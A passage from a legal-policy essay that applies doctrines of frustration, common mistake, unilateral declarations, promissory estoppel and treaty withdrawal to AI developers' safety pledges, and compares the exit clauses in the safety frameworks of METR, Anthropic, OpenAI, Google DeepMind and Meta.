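English law has a separate doctrine of common mistake, which is as narrow as frustration. In *The Great Peace* (2002), a salvage company, Tsavliris, hired a ship to stand by a damaged vessel. Both sides believed the two ships were about 35 miles apart, but they were about 410 miles apart. The Court of Appeal still made Tsavliris pay, because the hired ship could have arrived in time to provide several days of useful service. A common mistake counts only if it makes performance impossible or essentially different from what the parties agreed. The contract is then void from the start, and the court cannot adapt it.

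Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty because of an error about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist at the time. The assumption must have been an essential basis of that state's consent, but unlike Article 62, Article 48 does not require the other parties to have shared it. A state cannot rely on an error that its own conduct contributed to or that the circumstances should have led it to suspect. A wrong prediction does not qualify either, because it is not an error about something that existed when the state agreed.

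Suppose a developer chose a set of filters as safeguard Y and learns a year later that a simple trick, already known to a few people when it made the pledge, defeats them. An English court would probably leave the pledge alone, since the developer can still wait for the filters and then deploy. A court applying section 313(2) would ask what the parties would have agreed if they had known about the trick. They would probably have chosen a stronger safeguard, so a developer that finds a fault in its pledge cannot assume that correcting it will make the pledge less demanding.

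The fault may instead have made the pledge too strict. If X covers models that new evidence shows to be harmless, the German test supports a higher threshold. But the developer wrote the pledge and knew more about its models than anyone else, so it would have to explain why it could not have found this out earlier. UNIDROIT requires any fall in the value of what a party receives to be measured objectively, and disregards a mere change in that party's opinion. By the same standard, the developer would also need evidence that the pledge was mistaken, and becoming less worried about biological weapons would not be enough.

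### A bargain nobody made

Critics of adaptation object that it lets a court impose a contract the parties never agreed to. The Cour de cassation took this view in the canal case, holding that judges may not replace terms the parties freely accepted, however fair the new terms seem. French defenders of the old rule added that judges are badly placed to amend contracts, and that parties who cannot count on a judge to do so will write their own provisions for changed circumstances. Adaptation also burdens people who rely on a promise, because they must allow for the chance that a court will weaken it.

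Supporters of adaptation can reply that enforcing the old words may also produce a result nobody intended. The people who fixed the canal charges in the 1560s are unlikely to have meant the owner to maintain the canal three centuries later for almost nothing. Ending the contract would have left the landowners without a canal, which they had not agreed to either. The German test limits the judge's freedom by requiring the judge to consider what these particular parties would have accepted. Adaptation can also save a contract that is still useful, and UNIDROIT has argued for renegotiating and sharing losses when an obstacle seems temporary.

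This reply is more convincing about the parties' aims than about exact terms. The Antwerp judges admitted that they could not calculate what Scafom would have agreed to pay. A judge could be more confident that the example pledge was meant to keep dangerous biological help from the public, and could reject a revision that abandoned this aim. The objection is strongest when the developer rewrites its own pledge, because the party that benefits from the new terms then chooses them.

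### The tests cannot show whether the model has crossed X

The developer's tests are inconclusive, as some of Anthropic's have been, and it now says that the pledge no longer works.

Simple tests that once showed the developer's models to be below X can no longer do so, and the developer could call this a change. But the change was within its control, because it built the more capable models, and it could have taken the change into account, because it set a threshold in the expectation of building them.

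The developer's argument from mistake is better. A developer that makes a promise depend on a threshold assumes there is some way to tell when a model has crossed it, and the public may have shared that assumption. Section 313(2) could apply if, for example, independent experts had agreed that a test was sound and it later turned out to measure the wrong thing. But usually the developer chose both the threshold and the tests, and knew that the methods for measuring dangerous abilities were new and unreliable, so it accepted the risk of inconclusive results.

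The pledge forbids deploying a model above X but doesn't say who must prove whether a model is above X, so the developer may argue that it is free to deploy until tests show danger. Article 1190 of the French Civil Code interprets an ambiguous standard-form contract against the party that proposed it, and by analogy the pledge should be read against the developer. The purpose of the pledge supports the same reading. The developer should therefore treat the model as above X and wait for Y, unless it can show that the model is below X.

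That could keep a harmless model off the market for years if nobody can devise a better test. The developer would then have a fair reason to propose new terms, provided it published its results and withheld the model during the discussion. An adapted pledge might read as follows.

> The developer will not deploy a model without safeguard Y unless tests, with criteria published in advance, show the model is below threshold X. If the results are inconclusive, it will treat the model as above X. It may then give access only to vetted users, on systems it controls and can shut down, and only after an independent reviewer confirms that these limits protect the public as well as Y would. It will test the model again when a better method becomes available.

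These terms let the developer earn some money from a model it would otherwise have to shelve, while the public keeps the level of protection it was promised. The developer must still prove that the model is below X before deploying it generally without Y. If the pledge allowed deployment whenever the tests failed to prove danger, the developer would have a reason to test badly.

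## When a promise made by one party alone may be withdrawn

A safety framework is neither a contract nor a treaty. The builders, shipowners and states in the earlier cases had made agreements, and the other side had usually paid or promised something in return. The public never signed Anthropic's policy and gave nothing in return for it. A sceptic can fairly object that rules for leaving an agreement are irrelevant to a company that never made one.

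But the law sometimes holds a party to a promise it made alone. As with AI, the leading example in international law involved a powerful party, a dangerous technology and distant people who had no say in its use.

### The French statements of 1974

France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Pacific territories in 1966. Australia and New Zealand, worried about fallout, sued in May 1973. France denied that the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction, refused to appear, and continued testing despite the court's interim order. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. The president, the foreign minister and the defence minister made similar statements over the next four months, at press conferences, on television and at the UN General Assembly.

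In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France had bound itself by its public statements to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, so Australia's claim no longer had any object. The Court called it "well recognized" that unilateral declarations can create legal obligations. A state that makes a public declaration and intends to be bound by it is bound, even if no other state gives anything in return, accepts the declaration or reacts to it. Australia had told the Court that France's June announcement was not a firm undertaking. The Court based the obligation on good faith, the same principle that makes treaties binding.

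France had not said whether it could change its mind. The Court refused to read into its statements an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

The ruling was convenient for the judges, who, as Thomas Franck pointed out in *Word Made Law* (1975), chose not to decide whether the tests were illegal. French ministers denied the Court's authority, so they probably did not mean to take on a duty that it could enforce. The duty was also limited to what they had said. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

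### Two statements that created no obligation

Later judges were careful not to treat every public remark as legally binding. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), Burkina Faso relied on an interview that Mali's president had given to a news agency in 1975, during a border dispute between the two countries. He had said that Mali would accept the findings of an African mediation commission even if it drew the border through Mali's capital. The Court held that this did not bind Mali. France had been addressing the whole world and could not have made an agreement with everyone concerned, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound by the commission's findings.

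In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted to sue Rwanda under the Genocide Convention, but Rwanda had entered a reservation refusing the Court's jurisdiction. The Congo pointed to a speech in which Rwanda's justice minister promised that Rwanda would "shortly" withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The Court accepted that a minister can sometimes bind her state on matters within her field. But it treated this speech as a general declaration of intent, because a statement creates a legal obligation only if its terms are clear and specific, and the minister had not named the Genocide Convention or given a date.

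The example pledge is specific enough to pass the Rwandan test, because it names a threshold, a safeguard and a prohibited act. A promise to "work towards" better safeguards would fail. Intention to be bound is harder to establish. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy among its voluntary commitments, but that alone doesn't settle the question, since France also made its statements voluntarily. A developer that addresses the public also resembles France, because it cannot sign an agreement with everyone its models might harm.

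But a developer that wanted to be legally bound could have made a contract with a government or, in England, signed a deed, a formal document that makes a promise enforceable even if nobody gave anything for it. A developer that instead publishes a policy on its website and reserves the right to amend it has probably chosen not to take on a legal duty. *Nuclear Tests* is therefore a weak argument that safety frameworks are legally binding. It works better as an answer to the sceptic, because it shows that a promise nobody accepted can still have rules for its withdrawal.

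### Guiding Principle 10

Under Principle 10 of the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a state that has bound itself by a declaration cannot revoke it "arbitrarily". Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any specific terms in the declaration about revocation, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and the extent of any fundamental change in circumstances.

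The principles are guidance, not a treaty, and give no formula for weighing these factors. The Commission's commentary treats the list as open-ended. It also ties the last factor, the extent of the change, to the strict limits of Article 62. This does not fit easily with the wording of the principle, which treats that extent as a matter of degree. On a natural reading, a change too small to end a treaty could still help justify revoking a declaration on which nobody had relied.

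Article 62 protects only assumptions that both parties shared, so it also needs adapting for a declaration, which has only one party. A fair equivalent would count only assumptions that the declaring party made public at the time. France could not have revoked its promise on the basis of a private military forecast, because Australia could not have known that the promise depended on it. Similarly, a developer could not withdraw a commitment on the grounds that it had privately expected its rivals to hold back.

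### Promises that leave the promisor free

American and English courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. An illusory promise, one that leaves the promisor free to do as it likes, does not count as consideration. In *Strong v Sheffield* (1895), a creditor asked a woman to guarantee her husband's debt and said he would not collect it until he wanted his money. He waited about two years. New York's highest court held that she owed him nothing, because he had not bound himself to wait at all.

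A pledge not to deploy without safeguard Y "unless we change our minds" would be illusory in the same way. But a modest limit on the power to change a promise can be enough to keep it from being illusory. Halliburton, an oil services company, kept the right to amend its scheme for arbitrating disputes with employees. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2002 that the company's promise to arbitrate was not illusory, because it had to give ten days' notice of any amendment and could not apply one to a dispute it already knew about. In *Carey v 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeal court found a gym chain's promise to arbitrate illusory because the chain could change the rules retroactively.

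*Asmus v Pacific Bell* (2000) is even closer to the situation of a developer revising its framework. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, adopted a policy of retraining and reassigning its managers instead of laying them off. It said it would maintain the policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In 1991 it announced that it would end the policy in April 1992 to become more competitive, and former managers sued.

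The California Supreme Court assumed that the change named in the policy had not occurred. It still allowed Pacific Bell, by four votes to three, to end the policy, because the policy had no fixed end date and the company had kept it for a reasonable time, given reasonable notice, and not taken away benefits that employees had already earned. The majority also held that this power to end the policy did not make the promise illusory, since Pacific Bell had to honour the policy while it was in force. The dissenting judges would have held the company to the condition it had written.

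The majority required much less of Pacific Bell than Article 62 requires of a state. The company had to show only that it had ended the policy in an orderly way, not that circumstances had changed. That rule is sensible for an employment policy, since managers who receive notice can look for other work. It suits a promise about biological weapons less well, because notice gives most people no way to protect themselves. The managers had also given their labour in return, which made the policy part of a contract. Members of the public would need some other basis for asking a court to enforce a developer's promise.

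### Reliance and reasonable notice

In American law, promissory estoppel may provide a reason to enforce a one-sided promise. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a promise can bind without consideration if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The person who acted on the promise need not be the one who received it. The court may limit the remedy, for example by ordering the promisor to cover that person's losses instead of keeping the whole promise.

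In *Feinberg v Pfeiffer* (1959), a company's board promised Anna Feinberg $200 a month for life from whenever she chose to retire. She retired a year and a half later, and in 1956 new management cut the payments. A Missouri appeal court made the company pay in full, because she had relied on the promise in giving up a well-paid job and was by then too old to find another.

Communities that rely on a company's public statements have had less success. Ypsilanti, a Michigan township, gave General Motors tax relief after the company described the jobs its investment would support. General Motors later decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered it to keep production in the township, but the appeal court reversed him in 1993, reasoning that companies seeking tax relief naturally talk up their prospects and that General Motors had made no promise to stay. A developer's statement that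 it takes safety seriously would probably be unenforceable for the same reason, but the example pledge is a much more definite promise.

English promissory estoppel is narrower. It can stop a party from enforcing rights it has said it will not enforce, but it does not create a new right to sue, so an outsider could not use it to enforce a safety framework. The party that made the promise can usually resume its rights on reasonable notice, unless the other side can no longer return to its earlier position. In *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), a patent owner had stopped claiming certain payments from a manufacturer during the Second World War, and the House of Lords allowed it to claim them again after giving about nine months' notice.

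For a safety framework, the rule that a promise may be withdrawn on notice matters less than the exception for cases where those who relied on it cannot return to their earlier position. A company that postponed its own safeguards because it trusted another developer's pledge could resume work on them if given enough notice. But notice could not restore the public's earlier position once a developer had published a dangerous model for anyone to copy.

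### A framework that reserves amendment

The developer could add to the example pledge, "We may amend this pledge by publishing the new text 30 days in advance." An amendment that followed this procedure would be unlikely to be arbitrary under the first factor in Principle 10. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point about his company's framework in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the framework and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

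His concession matters because a power to amend can be read in more than one way. If a developer explains that it will update its pledge as the science improves, readers may expect better tests and safeguards. They have less reason to expect that the developer will drop the pledge if waiting becomes expensive. A developer that wants the power to do that should state it as plainly as the promise.

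Halliburton also could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about. By the same reasoning, the developer should be able to change the pledge for future models, but not for a model above X that it has already built and now wants to deploy. The pledge exists for that situation, and amending it then would make the promise close to illusory. Giving 30 days' notice would not fix this, since the public could do little in that time except object.

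Notice is of little use if readers can't find the change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level of its safety scale, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had removed the promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. The main version history did not expressly mention the removal, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. In 2023 it had also promised evaluations to give early warning of those thresholds, and Obsolete did not find these in the current policy. Publishing a marked-up copy is better than changing a policy silently, but a developer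 that withdraws a specific promise should identify it in the announcement.

If the amendment clause names an event, such as rivals deploying without Y, the developer can rely on the clause but, like Hungary in the Danube case, would struggle to argue that the event was an unforeseen change of circumstances. For any other event, the developer still has to explain why the change was fundamental.

### Who relied on the frameworks

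The second factor in Principle 10 depends on evidence about other people's decisions. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". A court would want to know who those people were, what they decided, and what they would otherwise have done.

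Employees are the group most likely to have such evidence, since someone may have joined Anthropic or turned down another job because of its pause commitment. A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* posted to the LessWrong forum recalled that Anthropic staff had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. If this is accurate, some staff believed in the commitment and encouraged outsiders to believe in it too. But this is one person's recollection, and the staff may have had no authority to speak for the company.

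Anthropic's share-offering documents show that the company values its employees' trust. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its mission helps it attract talented people, and warned that moving away from that mission, for instance under competitive pressure, could damage the culture on which its success depends. However, the mission is much broader than the safety framework, and an employee could believe in the mission without having relied on any particular term of the framework.

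Investors have a weaker claim. Anthropic published its prospectus eight months after it dropped the pause commitment, so nobody who buys shares based on that document can have relied on the old promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to threats to its business.

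The prospectus also leaves Anthropic's leaders a great deal of discretion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads it to mean that the company will not slow the pace of AI development on its own, and that a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic undertakes to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, but experts told Boston 25 News, for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that its governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure public benefit. A shareholder who later complained about a weaker safety framework would have trouble showing that the prospectus had promised a stronger one.

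Earlier investors might say that they paid for a cautious company. American courts have been unreceptive to similar claims. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code, because it considered the code aspirational. A pledge as definite as the example would be harder to dismiss as aspirational, but an investor would still have to prove a loss, and deploying a model sooner may well raise the share price.

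Legislators and rivals paid attention to Anthropic's framework. A commenter on a LessWrong post called the framework a likely catalyst for those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and linked it to the Seoul pledge and to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic had opposed the bill and later endorsed SB 53, which he considers far weaker.

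But a promise can influence people who do not rely on it. A legislator relied on the framework if she accepted a weaker law because she believed developers would keep their promises, though a vote usually has many causes. A rival relied on it if it held back a model because it trusted Anthropic to do the same. A rival that merely copied the framework can drop its copy without losing much. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to drop their own frameworks. That would be a serious effect of the withdrawal, but it would not harm those rivals.

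The public has the most at stake but would find it hardest to prove reliance. Most of the people safeguard Y protects have never read a safety framework, so they cannot have changed their plans because of one. If only provable reliance counted, a developer could most easily withdraw a promise made to the people who knew least about it. The judges in *Nuclear Tests* did not ask Australia to prove that it had relied on the French statements, and Australia had not even believed the first of them.

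## Exit clauses written in advance

A developer that expects to need a way out of its pledge can include an exit clause. The clause sets the conditions for leaving before the developer knows whether it will want to leave, which makes it harder to invent an excuse later. Commercial lawyers and arms negotiators have long drafted such clauses, and several AI developers have put one in their safety frameworks.

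### Force majeure clauses

Commercial contracts often contain a force majeure clause covering events such as war, flood or an embargo. The phrase has no fixed meaning in English law, so the clause's effect depends on the words the parties chose. If the clause covers the event and states the consequences, a court applies it instead of the doctrine of frustration. The parties can therefore agree on milder results than frustration allows, such as a later deadline.

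A broadly worded clause may not cover an extreme event. In *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick Kerr* (1918), contractors had agreed in July 1914 to build a reservoir within six years, with extra time for delays "whatsoever and howsoever occasioned". In 1916 the Ministry of Munitions ordered them to stop. The House of Lords held that the contract had ended through frustration despite the clause, because the parties had ordinary delays in mind, not a stoppage so long that it would turn the work into a different job.

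New York's highest court read a list of events just as closely in *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987). A roller-skating rink could not renew the liability insurance that its lease required. The lease's force majeure clause listed labour disputes, shortages of materials and government restrictions, and then "other similar causes". The court held that losing insurance was not similar to these events and did not excuse the rink.

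A clause may also require that the event caused the failure. In *Classic Maritime v Limbungan* (2019), a Malaysian company had promised to ship iron ore from Brazil. The mine closed after a dam burst, and the company relied on a clause covering accidents that directly affected its performance. But demand had already collapsed, and the trial judge found that the company would not have shipped the ore anyway. The Court of Appeal ordered it to pay about $20 million. Under a similar clause, a developer that had already decided to deploy without safeguard Y would not be excused because a rival did so first.

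*RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024) concerned what a party must do before it relies on such a clause. MUR had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company, which threatened to delay dollar payments. RTI offered to pay in euros and to cover any conversion costs, but MUR refused and suspended the shipments. The clause applied only to events that the affected party could not overcome by reasonable endeavours, and the arbitrators thought that MUR could have overcome the payment problem at no loss to itself by accepting euros.

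The Supreme Court unanimously found for MUR. MUR's duty was to try to keep the contract going as written, which entitled it to payment in dollars. Unless the contract clearly requires it, a party does not have to accept a different performance, however harmless. The judges valued certainty, because a business needs to know at once whether it may stop performing. Anyone who wants a developer to try half-measures, such as giving access only to vetted users, before it leaves a pledge should therefore write them into the exit clause.

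### Supreme interests and the bomb

Treaties work the same way. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, without proving a fundamental change of circumstances. Arms control treaties typically allow withdrawal when a state's supreme interests are at stake.

Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the withdrawing state, but the events must concern nuclear weapons, so a trade dispute would not qualify.

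North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, citing an American military exercise and nuclear inspectors' demand to see two suspect sites. The United States, Britain and Russia, which handle the treaty's formalities, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events of the kind the treaty requires. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and it suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only the last day remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether it left lawfully.

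In 1993, other governments could dispute North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing, and the three-month notice period gave them time to negotiate. In 2003, North Korea exploited the lack of any rule about suspending a notice and then reviving it.

### Two American exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. His government explained that other states and terrorist groups had acquired, or were seeking, weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles. Few people disputed these facts, but whether they jeopardised America's supreme interests was a matter of opinion, and the treaty let the United States decide.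 Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but he could not appeal against it. Thirty-two members of Congress sued to challenge the president's power to withdraw without Congress, but a federal judge dismissed their case without ruling on that question.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, had a nearly identical clause. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. It then suspended its own obligations, gave six months' notice in February 2019, and left on 2 August.

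This time the reason was a claim about a particular weapon. America's NATO allies backed the accusation. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, showed reporters what it said was the launch tube, and accused the United States of violations of its own. Unlike with the 2001 notice, a reader could at least see what evidence would settle the dispute. But the United States may have had other reasons for leaving. President Trump had complained in October 2018 that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

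### Leaving the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention on landmines is easier to leave. Under Article 20, a state must give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons, but it does not have to show that anything extraordinary has happened. The main restriction is the wartime rule that led Ukraine to try suspending the convention instead of withdrawing.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland, whose border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, announced its own plan to leave in April, and parliament approved the plan by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August.

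Nobody outside these countries could overrule their reasons, but the governments had to defend them before their own parliaments and remained bound by the ban for six months. Critics could accept that Russia was a threat and still argue that mines would harm civilians for decades and do little to stop an invasion. They could make that argument because the reasons were published, but the governments did not have to answer it before leaving.

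In several of these cases, the waiting period was more useful than the reasons because it gives a state time to withdraw a notice it regrets. An AI exit clause likewise needs a notice period before deployment, while the developer can still change its mind.

An exit clause can also strengthen a commitment. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that states accept deeper obligations when they know they can leave if things go badly. But he warned that a promise is worth little if leaving is too easy.

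### From an admission of danger to a footnote

METR's 2023 template for safety frameworks covered the case where careless rivals rush ahead. A developer could then continue scaling, which means building ever more capable models, without the protections it had promised, but only after it had exhausted other avenues and openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. A shipowner that invokes force majeure claims to have done nothing wrong, whereas this developer would have to admit to doing something dangerous, which no company would do lightly.

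Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had an exit clause for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful in the defence. Anthropic might then substantially loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments and presenting its case to the public as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with a weaker safety policy would not have met this test. The clause reads like a supreme-interest clause with a higher threshold, and it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions to respond to the emergency, not to stay in business during it.

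The second policy, in October 2024, widened the clause and moved it to a footnote. The clause now applied if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world. It no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its safeguards. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

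The footnote kept part of METR's admission but did not require Anthropic to exhaust other avenues. Anthropic would lobby for regulation alongside the departure rather than before it. The footnote also set no minimum for the remaining safeguards.

The position of an exit clause on the page matters too. In *Spurling v Bradshaw* (1956), Lord Justice Denning said that some contract terms were so harsh that a party could rely on them only if they were in red ink with a red hand pointing to them. English courts still require fair notice of an unusual and burdensome term if the other party has not signed the document. Williams and Freund found that many readers took Anthropic's pause commitment as binding and that the company did not correct them. The clause allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct qualified the policy's central promise, and a footnote was poor notice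 of it. Anthropic never used the clause and amended the policy instead.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the most carefully limited of these clauses, under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the danger that one developer's model adds to existing danger. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions.

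- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, but the framework does not let OpenAI drop its safeguards just because a rival has released a model. OpenAI must show that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and then keep its own stronger than the rival's.

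Staying more protective than a rival may require very little, since almost any filter is enough if the rival has no safeguards. Other developers could adopt the same clause and lower their own safeguards to just above those of the most careless company. Limiting risk therefore depends mainly on the clause's condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. Williams and Freund see a perverse incentive in this kind of reasoning, because a developer that wants to deploy has every reason to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. Several developers could each make that argument by pointing to the others, while their models together made the danger much worse.

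The requirement of rigorous confirmation is harder to meet than it looks. In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position would struggle to prove that a particular rival's standards were lower unless the rival had published its model for anyone to test or outsiders had broken its protections.

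OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so the committee could find weaker safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's model was already available, without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its standard. OpenAI could close this gap by applying the conditions whenever a rival's conduct affects the decision.

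The clause may not last much longer. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, described a framework for its new practices as unfinished. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained its new layers of monitoring and containment. The Frontier Governance Framework cannot be the promised replacement because it dates from May, before the announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December, so the April 2025 clause remains the latest public wording.

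### Anthropic turns the clause round

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) reverses the structure of the older clauses, which began with a duty to keep strong safeguards and named events that would relax it. In Appendix A, the duty to delay begins only if certain events occur. That duty covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

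Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That delay lasts until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall risk reduction. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

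The reversal changes what happens when Anthropic knows too little about its competitors. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that another developer was acting dangerously. Under Appendix A, neither duty to delay arises without evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. The duty that depends on competitors' good conduct also falls away if even one of them is careless.

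Other parts of the policy partly make up for this. Anthropic will maintain at least its existing protections against its models helping with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, whatever its competitors do. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other developers, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total, which preserves something of METR's admission.

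Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research among the amendments since February. The same kind of ability defined "highly capable" in February.

A delay alone doesn't show that Appendix A is working, because a company can choose to wait when no clause requires it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety. Outsiders can learn little from a voluntary delay about what a company would do under pressure.

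### Google DeepMind and Meta

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of some safeguards may depend on what its rivals do, but it has no comparable set of conditions. It presents these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and explains that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It does not specify how many rivals would have to fall short, or commit the company to announcing that it is relying on this reservation.

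Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month set thresholds that depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model was below the threshold. The framework had no separate exit clause tied to rivals' actions, but this test has a similar effect, and Meta would not have to acknowledge departing from its commitments.

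### The clauses compared

| Clause | Trigger | Notice | Admission | Limit on the departure | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Extraordinary events that the state decides have jeopardised its supreme interests | Three months | Statement of the events | None | None |
| METR's template, 2023 | Dangerous scaling by others, with other avenues exhausted | No fixed period | Scaling is no longer safe | Last resort only | None named |
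| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause global catastrophe | Consultation with governments, no fixed period | Public case as far as possible | Emergency response in which AI helps | None with a veto |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing serious risk | None | Overall risk, including from its own models | No minimum safeguards | None named |
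| OpenAI, 2025 | Confirmed rival with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | None before the change | The adjustment itself | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards stronger than the rival's | Internal committee, leadership, then board committee |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No duty to delay unless Anthropic leads or all relevant rivals are safe | None | Significant absolute risk, in risk reports | Existing biological and chemical protections stay | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |

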